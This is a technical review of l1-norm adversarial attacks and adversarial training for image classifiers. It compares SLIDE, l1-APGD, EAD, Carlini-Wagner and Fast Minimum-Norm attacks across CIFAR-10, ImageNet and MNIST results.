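Poor tuning does more harm in adversarial training, because the network can adapt to the attack's weaknesses. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against SLIDE with the default k = 0.01, ten steps and a budget of 12. At first the network became robust to both SLIDE and a stronger test attack, l1-APGD with 100 iterations. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly 0%, but it remained robust to the ten-step SLIDE attack on both training and test images.

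This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, was already known from training with one-step l-infinity attacks, but here it occurred with a ten-step attack. A developer who tested the network only with the training attack would have thought the training had worked. l1-APGD also relies on the network's gradients, so they were still useful, and the network had learned to resist only one way of following them.

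Croce and Hein suggest that SLIDE generates perturbations with little variation in sparsity, so the network never trains on the rest of the allowed set. Their results with ten-step training attacks fit this idea:

| Training attack | Density | Robust accuracy at a budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | fixed at 0.01 | close to 0% |
| SLIDE | fixed at 0.05 | around 50% |
| l1-APGD | starts at 0.05, then adapts | 59.7% |

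Raising the density to 0.05 prevented the collapse but produced a less robust network, which Croce and Hein attribute to the weaker training attack. The adaptive attack started from the same density and did about ten points better, but it also used exact projection and a varying step size, so the adaptive density may not account for the whole gain. The 59.7% accuracy is a worst case over several attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein's own collection of attacks, which includes l1-APGD, left 60.3%, so the network may have overfitted slightly to its training attack.

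Tramèr and Boneh's earlier remedy was to choose the density at random and take 20 steps instead of 10. Their network kept 66.2% accuracy against three l1 attacks, at a smaller budget of about 7.8. They changed the density and the number of steps together, so the result does not show which mattered more. Random density may not be enough on its own. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also varies the number of coordinates, but Croce and Hein cite a network from that paper that was trained only against l1 attacks and kept less than 8% accuracy at a budget of 12.

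Training against several norms at once can also improve l1 robustness. Croce and Hein note that two earlier groups obtained their most l1-robust networks this way, possibly because l2 and l-infinity attacks supply the dense perturbations that l1 attacks leave out. But the network then has to resist more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worse of an l1 and an l-infinity attack for each image, and it kept 62.5% accuracy under l1 and 65.7% under l-infinity. Networks trained against only one of these attacks kept 66.2% under l1 and 71.0% under l-infinity. With a well-tuned l1 attack, training against l1 alone therefore gives better l1 robustness, and mixed training is worthwhile only if the developer also needs protection under the other norms.

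### Denser training steps

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, trace the collapse to steps that change only the top few coordinates. In their analysis, these steps are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to those and stays vulnerable to denser ones within the same l1 budget. This also helps explain why Jiang and colleagues find l1 training more prone to collapse than l2 or l-infinity training, where the steepest steps change nearly every coordinate.

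Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes one dense l2 step and then projects the result onto an l1 ball:

δ ← P(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂), with α = √ε.

The ball used in training has radius 2ε, twice the budget that the network is meant to resist. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the step has an l2 length of 3.46 and the l1 limit is 24. If the 3,072 gradient components followed a normal distribution and δ started at zero, the projection would leave about 770 coordinates changed, 25 times as many as one SLIDE step changes. Such a dense step is a weak test of robustness when used alone, but in training this weakness matters less than the wider range of perturbations that training covers.

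Fast-EG-l1 produced a CIFAR-10 network with 50.27% robust accuracy after 0.67 hours of training. The best other one-step method reached 48.35%, while multi-step training with APGD reached 55.77% but took 2.58 hours. Jiang and colleagues present their method as having no extra settings, yet the training radius has a large effect:

| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
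|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

Any radius from 1.5ε to 3ε works fairly well. A radius of 2ε also gave the best results among the fast methods on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, so a developer can probably keep the default. Setting the radius to ε, the obvious choice, would lower robust accuracy by 12 points.

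In 2024 Zhong and Liu still described l1 adversarial training as slow to converge and unstable. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, found that collapse also occurs outside l1, when training uses one-step attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. Remedies designed for other norms do not fix it properly, because a single step picks poor locations for the changes. Training with several budgets, an idea similar to Fast-EG-l1's enlarged radius, improves the locations somewhat but, as Zhong and colleagues report, makes training unstable.

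*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) varies the norm for fast training, using lp attacks with p between 2 and infinity. At each iteration, the attack replaces the whole perturbation with the steepest lp step of length ε, computed from the gradient at the current perturbation. The attack has no separate step size, but the developer has to choose p, which controls how evenly the attack spreads the change, much as the density does in an l1 attack. Since p has to be at least 2, the method does not provide a new l1 attack. For l1 training, developers still have to choose between the speed of one dense step and the 5.5 points of extra robust accuracy that multi-step APGD gave on CIFAR-10 in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

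## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives results for every perturbation budget, so these attacks are useful for comparing defences. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a series of l2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

The attacker wants a small perturbation and a wrong label, and these aims conflict. Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD combine the two aims in a weighted sum, which they minimize, and search for the right weighting. The later Fast Minimum-Norm attack instead limits the perturbation's size and adjusts the limit at every iteration.

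### How l1 and l2 penalties act

A penalty attack minimises the size of the perturbation δ plus c times a loss f, which is positive until the attack succeeds. The constant c sets how much larger a perturbation the attacker will accept for a given decrease in f.

The penalties act much like the projections. The l2 penalty shrinks every change in proportion to its size, while the l1 penalty subtracts a constant amount. The usual l2 penalty is the squared norm, so each coordinate contributes δᵢ², with a slope of 2δᵢ. A gradient step of size 0.1 on this penalty alone shrinks a change of 0.40 to 0.32 and a change of 0.01 to 0.008.

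An l1 penalty with weight β adds β|δᵢ| for each change δᵢ, and the slope of this term has size β however small the change is. With β = 0.2, the same step shrinks a change of 0.40 to 0.38 and removes a change of 0.01, if the algorithm stops at zero instead of stepping past it.

The loss pushes each coordinate away from its original value. Suppose that f falls linearly as five coordinates change, with slopes of size 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Under the squared l2 penalty alone, the optimal change to a coordinate with slope sᵢ is c·sᵢ/2, so all five change. With the l1 penalty added, the optimal change is (c·sᵢ − β)/2 if c·sᵢ is larger than β, and zero otherwise. The two perturbations below lower f by the same amount, 0.176.

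| Penalty | c | Sizes of the changes | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared l2 | 1 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.025, 0.01 | 0.485 | 0.297 | 0.250 |
| squared l2 plus 0.2 times l1 | 1.51 | 0.277, 0.126, 0, 0, 0 | 0.403 | 0.305 | 0.277 |

The l1 penalty lowers the l1 norm by 17% but raises the l2 and l-infinity norms, because the steepest coordinate has to change more to make up for the three that stay unchanged.

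Carlini and Wagner found that a plain l-infinity penalty works badly because it acts only on the largest change, so gradient descent swings back and forth between two coordinates of nearly equal size. Their l-infinity attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes are below it.

### The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack

For a target class t, the l2 attack solves

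minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Z_t(x′), −κ).

The Zᵢ are the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, f is the gap between the highest logit and the target class's logit. Once the target's logit is the highest, f is zero and only the norm penalty affects the optimization. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds all the others by κ. This requires a larger perturbation, but one that is more likely to fool other networks too.

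Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions before choosing this one. On MNIST, cross-entropy gave l2 perturbations about a quarter larger when the target was a random wrong class. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding one value of c that works for the whole search. The slope of cross-entropy averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a rise by a factor of about 500,000. A c large enough to start the search therefore makes the loss far outweigh the norm penalty near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c can work throughout.

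To stay within the pixel range, the attack replaces each coordinate by

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searches over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. Clipping after each step would disturb optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the loss can leave a coordinate stuck far outside the range, where the slope is zero.

The attacker still has to find c. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner take the smallest c that succeeds, searching separately for each image because the right value differs. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best size in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. They tried 20 values of c for each attack in their comparison of loss functions, with 10,000 iterations per value.

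### EAD: adding an l1 penalty

EAD, the attack of Chen and colleagues, keeps Carlini and Wagner's loss and adds β times the l1 norm:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Statisticians call this mixture of penalties an elastic net. Setting β to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner objective.

Each iteration first takes an ordinary gradient step on c · f + ‖δ‖₂², which proposes a new value for every coordinate. EAD then compares the proposal with the original value. If they differ by more than β, it moves the proposal back by β and cuts it off at 0 or 1. If they differ by β or less, it restores the original value. With β = 0.05, four coordinates might go as follows:

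| Original value | Proposed value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 (reset) |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.00 (1.05, cut off at the limit) |

Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 in their main experiments, which is only a quarter of a grey level. But EAD applies the rule at each of 1,000 iterations, so a change remains only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

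EAD is based on iterative shrinkage-thresholding, which multiplies the l1 weight by the step size to get the threshold, so a shorter step shrinks the changes less. EAD's printed update instead subtracts the full β. At the initial step size of 0.01, a β of 0.001 has the same effect as an l1 weight of 0.1 in the objective, and this effective weight grows as the step size decays. The β in EAD is therefore better understood as a threshold than as the weight in the formula above.

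EAD searches over c as Carlini and Wagner do. It tries nine values for each image, starting from 0.001, and runs 1,000 iterations for each. Every iterate that the network assigns to the target class is a candidate for the final example, and Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing among them:

- The elastic-net rule takes the candidate with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².
- The l1 rule takes the candidate with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

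Suppose one candidate has an l1 norm of 8 and an l2 norm of 0.5, and another has an l1 norm of 6 and an l2 norm of 0.6. With β = 0.001, their elastic-net scores are 0.258 and 0.366, so the elastic-net rule picks the first candidate, while the l1 rule picks the second. The l1 term contributes only 0.008 to the first score, so at this β the elastic-net rule comes close to choosing the smallest l2 norm.

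### Why the tanh substitution fails with an l1 penalty

An attacker could also add the l1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's attack and keep the tanh substitution. But the slope of |δᵢ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and an ordinary optimiser keeps stepping across that point. If the penalty moves a coordinate by 0.01 per step, a change of 0.004 becomes −0.006, then 0.004 again. EAD's reset rule can set a change to exactly zero, but it does not work on w, the variable introduced by the substitution, because the penalty is then the absolute value of an expression containing tanh.

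Chen and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with random target classes. The table gives the average l1 norm, and the EAD results use the elastic-net rule.

| β | tanh substitution | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.0001 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
| 0.001 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

The EAD paper concludes that the tanh substitution barely responds to β and attributes this to the inefficiency of gradient methods on functions with corners. The comparison overstates the difference, though, because β is the actual weight on the l1 penalty in the tanh version, while EAD uses it as a threshold, which has a much stronger effect. An EAD threshold of 0.0001 corresponds to an initial weight of about 0.01. At those settings, the l1 norm is 10.40 for EAD and 11.51 for the substitution, so EAD still does better, but much of the gap at equal β probably comes from this difference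 in scale.

### Perturbation sizes in the 2017 experiments

Chen and colleagues attacked undefended small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an undefended Inception-v3 for ImageNet. They compared EAD with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with one-step and ten-step fast gradient attacks. The table gives the results for a random wrong target class, with β = 0.001 for EAD. The perturbation sizes are averages over successful attacks only.

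| Dataset and attack | Success | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner l2 | 100% | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10: one-step l1 fast gradient | 48.8% | 51.97 | 1.480 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-10: ten-step l1 fast gradient | 100% | 17.53 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10: EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10: EAD, l1 rule | 100% | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
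| ImageNet: Carlini-Wagner l2 | 100% | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet: one-step l1 fast gradient | 1% | 61.0 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet: ten-step l1 fast gradient | 77% | 526.4 | 1.609 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet: EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet: EAD, l1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

With the l1 rule, EAD's perturbations had an l1 norm 55% smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 and 82% smaller on ImageNet. As in the five-coordinate example, the other norms were larger. On CIFAR-10 the l2 norm was 56% larger, and the largest single change was 43 grey levels instead of 11. On MNIST the l1 norm was 14.11 instead of 22.46, while the l2 norm was 2.21 instead of 1.97. The small perturbation sizes for the one-step attack on ImageNet come from the 1% of cases in which it worked.

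The fast gradient attacks had enough computation, since the ten-step version used 10,000 gradients per image to search for the smallest working budget, compared with 9,000 for EAD. Their weakness was probably the dense l1 step, which points the same way as an l2 step. The averages on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, because the effective support calculated from them, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², is about 1,200 coordinates for both the ten-step l1 attack and Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, but about 100 for EAD with the l1 rule.

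These results showed that there were much smaller l1 perturbations than earlier attacks had found. They provide little evidence about how EAD compares with later l1 attacks such as SLIDE and l1-APGD, or about networks trained to resist attacks.

Raising β lowers the l1 norm only up to a point. The averages below come from a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the l1 rule, so the row for β = 0.001 differs slightly from the table above.

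| β | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.03 | 0.400 | 0.052 |
| 0.0001 | 7.70 | 0.472 | 0.089 |
| 0.001 | 6.13 | 0.617 | 0.171 |
| 0.005 | 5.15 | 0.894 | 0.372 |
| 0.01 | 5.28 | 0.958 | 0.417 |
| 0.05 | 6.57 | 1.234 | 0.573 |

The l1 norm rises again when β exceeds 0.005, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking. At β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, a coordinate can leave its original value only if c times its slope exceeds 5. The attack then needs a large c, and the coordinates that move probably overshoot. A β of about 0.005 is best on this network for an attacker who cares only about l1, but the l2 norm there is more than twice its value at β = 0.00001.

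### Fast Minimum-Norm: adjusting the budget during the attack

The search over c makes penalty attacks slow, because each new value means another full run. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, removed the penalty. Their attack, FMN, handles l1, l2, l-infinity and the l0 count, although *σ-zero* (2024) has since introduced a specialised attack for the last of these. FMN uses the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score as its loss L, so L is negative once the network is wrong. Each iteration has three parts:

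1. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient g of L at the current perturbed image.
2. **Budget.** If the attack has not yet succeeded, set ε to ‖δ‖ + L/‖g‖*, where ‖g‖* is the dual norm. This is the estimated distance to a flat decision boundary. After the first success, lower ε by a fraction γ whenever the current image fools the network and raise it by γ whenever it does not. When lowering it, never leave ε above the smallest successful norm so far.
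3. **Perturbation.** Move δ by a distance α in the direction −g/‖g‖₂, project it onto the ball of radius ε, and clip it to the pixel range.

Both γ and α shrink during the run, so ε swings around the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts.

The choice of norm affects the distance estimate and the projection. Suppose L is 2 at the original image and g has an l2 norm of 4 and a largest entry of 0.5. The first budget is 2/4 = 0.5 under l2 and 2/0.5 = 4 under l1. If the l1 attack succeeds with a perturbation of l1 norm 4 and γ is 0.05, the next budget is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If the attack fails at 3.8, the budget rises to 3.8 × 1.05 = 3.99.

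FMN takes the same step before projection under the l1 and l2 norms. With slopes of size 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 and α = 1, this step makes changes of size 0.84, 0.51, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.03. For a budget of 0.8, the l2 projection reduces them to 0.67, 0.40, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03, and the l1 projection reduces them to 0.57, 0.23, 0, 0 and 0. All the zeros come from the projection, so FMN has no update density parameter.

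FMN projects first and clips afterwards, which can leave part of an l1 budget unused. This doesn't inflate the perturbation sizes it reports, because FMN measures δ after clipping. But it may still miss small perturbations with many coordinates at their pixel limits.

FMN builds on DDN, a 2019 attack that also adjusts a budget but works only under l2. DDN rescales δ to a norm of exactly ε at every iteration. Pintor and colleagues argue that this hampers the search under sparse norms, so FMN leaves δ unchanged when it is already within budget.

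### What remains to tune, and FMN's current standing

With FMN, the attacker no longer has to choose c, β, a decision rule or a starting budget, but still sets the initial values of α and γ, the number of iterations and the starting point. Pintor and colleagues tried 12 combinations on each of three robust CIFAR-10 networks. They recorded the median perturbation size with the best combination for each image and with a single combination for all images.

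| Network's training | l1, best per image | l1, one for all | l2, best per image | l2, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 3.04 | 4.28 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| l-infinity, extra data | 3.43 | 4.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| l2 | 8.26 | 9.52 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Using a single setting, instead of the best of 12 runs for each image, raised the median by 15–41% under l1 but by at most 10% under l2. Some of the increase arises because taking the best of 12 runs helps any attack, but this applies to both norms. The l1 version therefore depends more on its settings, even without an update density. It was still steadier than another attack that follows the decision boundary, whose l1 median on the l2-trained network rose from 8.62 to 17.13.

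*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes FMN's loss, step-size schedule and update rule adjustable. *HO-FMN* (2024) also starts with an unlimited perturbation budget, so the size of the perturbation doesn't limit the first steps of the search.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation any attack found. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, PDPGD led with 93.2%, followed by l1-APGD with 90.9%, while EAD came fifth with about 70%. PDPGD also shrinks and resets coordinates under l1, but it adjusts the weighting between loss and norm as it runs, so it needs no separate search over c. Under l1 on ImageNet, l1-APGD led with 98.0%, EAD was again fifth with 90.7%, and FMN fell outside the top five. FMN did better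 under l2 on CIFAR-10, scoring 90.8%, about two points behind DDN.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was not among the top five under l2. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search over c drastically to fit the limit, so the ranking reflects how much computation the attack needs as well as the quality of its objective. The implementation also affects an attack's score. EAD, for example, scored only 53.3% on CIFAR-10 in another library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

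Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, as FMN does, so that its size does not affect the step length. EAD uses the raw gradient, so changing c also changes the step length, which may partly explain EAD's lower score.

In 2026 FMN is still in use, more often alongside other attacks than alone. Shirian and colleagues use it as one of three standard l1 attacks, and on an ImageNet vision transformer it fooled the network on more images than SLIDE or l1-APGD. Scionis and colleagues include it in a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which contains neither EAD nor Carlini and Wagner's attack. An algorithm divides 12,000 passes per image among the pool, and it gave FMN 300 under l1, none under l2 and 1,000 under l-infinity. The algorithm counts only what each attack adds to the others, so a small share does not prove that an attack is weak. The largest l1 share, 9,000 passes, went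 to a new attack that combines FMN's adjustable budget with the sparse steps and exact projection of l1-APGD.

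## Effectiveness and computing cost under each norm

With 100 iterations each, one l1 attack reduces a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 27%, while another reduces it only to 45%. The results of the leading l2 and l-infinity attacks differ less. A poor choice of attack therefore overstates a network's robustness more under l1, where slower attacks are not always stronger.

### l1 attacks compared on CIFAR-10

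Croce and Hein compared eight attacks at an l1 budget of 12, using 12 networks and 1,000 test images. The attacks included SLIDE, EAD, FAB, l1-APGD and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. They also included ALMA, a penalty attack that adjusts its penalty weight as it runs. The table gives the accuracy of three networks under six of the attacks. The times are for a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

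| Attack | Iterations | Time for 1,000 images | l1-trained network | l2-trained network | l-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 87.1% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| SLIDE | 100 | 25 s | 66.6% | 32.3% | 14.2% |
| ALMA | 100 | 25 s | 65.0% | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| l1-APGD | 100 | 27 s | 61.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% |
| FAB | 100 | 32 s | 67.5% | 37.0% | 20.9% |
| EAD | 9 × 100 | 105 s | 64.6% | 37.7% | 14.5% |
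| Brendel–Bethge | 100 | 149 s | 62.4% | 35.2% | 12.2% |

l1-APGD was the strongest attack on all three networks and on 11 of the 12, and it took only two seconds longer than SLIDE. EAD took four times as long, because it repeats its search for nine penalty weights, and still left 3 to 11 points more accuracy. The earlier finding that 25 iterations of l1-APGD beat 100 of the older l1 versions of PGD means that an attacker can get a better result for about a quarter of the computation.

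The Brendel–Bethge attack makes almost the same number of passes through the network as l1-APGD, so most of its 149 seconds must be spent on other calculations. These take longer for larger images. On ImageNet, 100 steps of the Brendel–Bethge attack on 1,000 images took 3,612 seconds, about 14 times as long as the 254 seconds for l1-APGD.

Croce and Hein then ran the attacks with about ten times as much computation. They used ten restarts for SLIDE and Brendel–Bethge, and 1,000 iterations per penalty weight for EAD. They ran l1-APGD ten times, five with cross-entropy and five with a loss based on score differences.

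| Attack | l1-trained network | l2-trained network | l-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 65.9% | 28.1% | 8.7% |
| EAD | 63.3% | 33.9% | 12.5% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 59.9% | 24.2% | 5.9% |
| l1-APGD | 60.3% | 24.2% | 4.9% |

With this much computation, Brendel–Bethge matches l1-APGD on the l2-trained network. On the l1-trained network, whose training used l1-APGD, it fools the network on four more images in 1,000. Ten runs of SLIDE still left more accuracy on each of these networks than a single run of l1-APGD.

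Stronger attacks also lowered several published accuracies. Croce and Hein made an l1 version of AutoAttack by combining their l1-APGD runs with FAB and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It reduced the l1 accuracies of three networks trained against several norms from a published 53–55% to 46.5%, 46.8% and 51.9%. A fourth defence fell from a published 81.2% to 15.1%, although Croce and Hein had to retrain that network because its developers could not share the original.

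The collection includes Square Attack because of networks like the one with discontinuous output, on which a sparser SLIDE step had worked best. That network classifies 79.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.9% under FAB, 72.6% under Brendel–Bethge, 41.4% under l1-APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under Square Attack. On the other 11 networks, Square Attack left accuracy 8 to 23 points higher than l1-APGD did, so it is useful as a check for gradient masking but does not replace a gradient attack.

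### The same network under different norms

Training against attacks in one norm can give little protection against attacks in another. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% under those attacks but only 16.4% under l1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255. A second network, trained against those l1 attacks, had 66.2% accuracy under them and 53.4% under the l-infinity attacks.

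Protection seems to carry over better from l1 to l-infinity than the other way. The l-infinity budget in this experiment is only half the usual one, though, which makes the l-infinity test easier. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the usual budgets on networks from several research groups, and the same asymmetry appears in a weaker form:

| Network trained against | l1 budget 12 | l2 budget 0.5 | l-infinity budget 8/255 |
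|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| l2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| l-infinity | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The l2 and l-infinity rows are the fairest pair to compare, because those networks share an architecture and come from the same software library. The network trained with l-infinity scored 21.5 points lower under l1 than the one trained with l2, and 21.4 points higher under l-infinity. The other two networks differ in more than their training norm. The jointly trained network predates the stronger l1 attacks, and its developers trained it with an l1 attack that later proved weak, so the first and last rows don't show that joint training is pointless.

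All four networks keep about 60% accuracy or more under l2 attacks, partly because the l2 budget is comparatively tight. Training against attacks that change a limited number of pixels gave almost no l1 robustness. Two networks trained this way kept 0.0% and 0.2% accuracy under l1 attacks.

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each network's curve of accuracy against budget. They compare this area with that of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the most robust network for that image. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first of 20 under l-infinity ranks 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. The l1-trained network ranks first under l1, third under l2 and 16th under l-infinity.

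Rankings on ImageNet agree much better across norms, but all ten networks were trained against l-infinity attacks, so the results don't test the effect of the training norm. They do show that other design choices matter, since the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 1.7% to 40.9% at an l1 budget of 40, a wider range than the 27.7% to 53.9% under l-infinity.

### A task where no classifier resists both norms

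Tramèr and Boneh's two-feature task, which showed earlier how a gradient's shape affects its vulnerability, also gives a short proof that robustness to both l1 and l-infinity can be impossible. In that task, one strong feature usually equals the label y, and many noisy weak features average ηy, with η small. The proof needs only two simple attacks:

- The l-infinity attack shifts every weak feature by −2ηy. Their averages become −ηy, exactly as they would be for the opposite label. The strong feature stays the same.
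- The l1 attack reverses the sign of the strong feature, which uses a budget of 2. The weak features stay the same.

After the l-infinity attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature that looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1. An input labelled −1 has the same probability distribution after the l1 attack, so no classifier can tell the two apart, even though their correct labels differ.

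If a classifier answers +1 on 90% of such inputs, it is right on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged. Since both labels are equally common, accuracy under the l-infinity attack and accuracy under the l1 attack always add up to 100%. A better attack can only lower this total, and a different architecture or training method cannot raise it, because neither attack uses the network's gradient.

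The proof depends on budgets just large enough to reverse all the evidence of one kind. In this task a single number carries the strong evidence, and an l1 budget of 2 is enough to reverse it. The evidence for a label in a photograph is rarely so concentrated. Tramèr and Boneh write that distributions like the one in this task are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics with some of the same properties.

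Their own CIFAR-10 results rule out the extreme case at the budgets they used. For the network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image, the accuracies under l1 and l-infinity add up to 128%. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower under l1 and 5.3 points lower under l-infinity than that of the specialised networks, which is a modest trade-off. Only 1.4% of the images withstood the l1 attacks but not the l-infinity attacks.

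The jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised examples because they learned no features that resist both attacks. Alternatively, such features may exist but require more data to learn than CIFAR-10 provides. The proof does not address this possibility.

### An MNIST network with misleading gradients

Comparing norms on one network is fair only if the attack works properly under each of them. Tramèr and Boneh found a case on MNIST where this condition was not met, using budgets of 10 for l1, 2 for l2 and 0.3 for l-infinity. The gradient-free attacks in the table use only the network's predicted labels.

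| Network trained against | l1: SLIDE | l1: gradient-free | l2: PGD | l2: gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| l1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| l2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

The gradient attacks are stronger in the second and third rows, as expected, but in the first row they miss most of the adversarial examples. Someone who tested this network only with gradient attacks would wrongly conclude that l-infinity training had also made it robust to l1 and l2 attacks.

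The cause is the thresholds that the first layer had learned. Nearly all its filters have very small weights, but three have one large weight each and respond to single pixels. In the network that Mądry and colleagues had released, the three compute approximately

max(0, 0.6(x − 0.3)), max(0, 1.34(x − 0.3)) and max(0, 0.86(x − 0.7)),

where x is the brightness of a pixel. Most MNIST pixels are black background, with x = 0. If an attacker brightens one of them to 0.3, all three outputs remain zero. At full brightness they are 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26, which overrides the faint signal from the other filters.

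An l1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and an l2 budget of 2 can turn four. The attacker has to know which pixels to change, but every threshold filter has zero slope at x = 0, so the gradient doesn't show what would happen beyond 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two images and found sharp steps. The gradient-free attack found its adversarial examples in directions at right angles to those that PGD explored.

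Under l-infinity with a budget of 0.3, black pixels stay between 0 and 0.3 and white ones between 0.7 and 1, so hardly any threshold filter switches on or off. Within these ranges, the loss is flat but smooth, and its gradient still gives the attacker a useful direction. Accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under a gradient-free attack. Other researchers had blamed the network's small gradients, but that would not explain why gradient attacks still work best under l-infinity.

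Learning thresholds can also reduce the training loss. Under l2 PGD, the l-infinity-trained network is more accurate than the network trained against that attack (78.1% compared with 74.7%), so thresholds would have lowered the l2-trained network's loss. That network became genuinely robust only because training settled on a solution with a higher loss. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms did learn thresholds, which is part of the reason the better of them kept only 52% accuracy.

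The l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network does not have this problem. Under l1, SLIDE reduced its accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free attack reduced it only to 52.7%. Colour photographs have many pixels with intermediate values, so a threshold at 0.3 would be much worse at separating clean pixels from altered ones.

### Attacks with equal numbers of passes

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, allows at most 2,000 passes per image. It also includes fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, which have to search for the right perturbation budget. They start from 10 under l1, 1 under l2 or 1/255 under l-infinity, then double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success. Once they have an upper and a lower limit, they narrow the gap by bisection. The search's ten attempts share the 2,000 passes, so each one is short.

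The table gives the first- and fifth-ranked attacks under each norm, with scores for how closely their perturbations match the smallest found. "Targeted APGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Images and norm | Best attack | Fifth attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | EAD, about 70% | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | FMN, 90.8% | 2 |
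| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | PDPGD, 90.8% | 7 |
| ImageNet, l1 | l1-APGD, 98.0% | EAD, 90.7% | 7 |
| ImageNet, l2 | DDN, at least 98.1% | APGD, 95.9% | at least 2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | targeted APGD, 99.2% | APGD, 97.0% | 2 |

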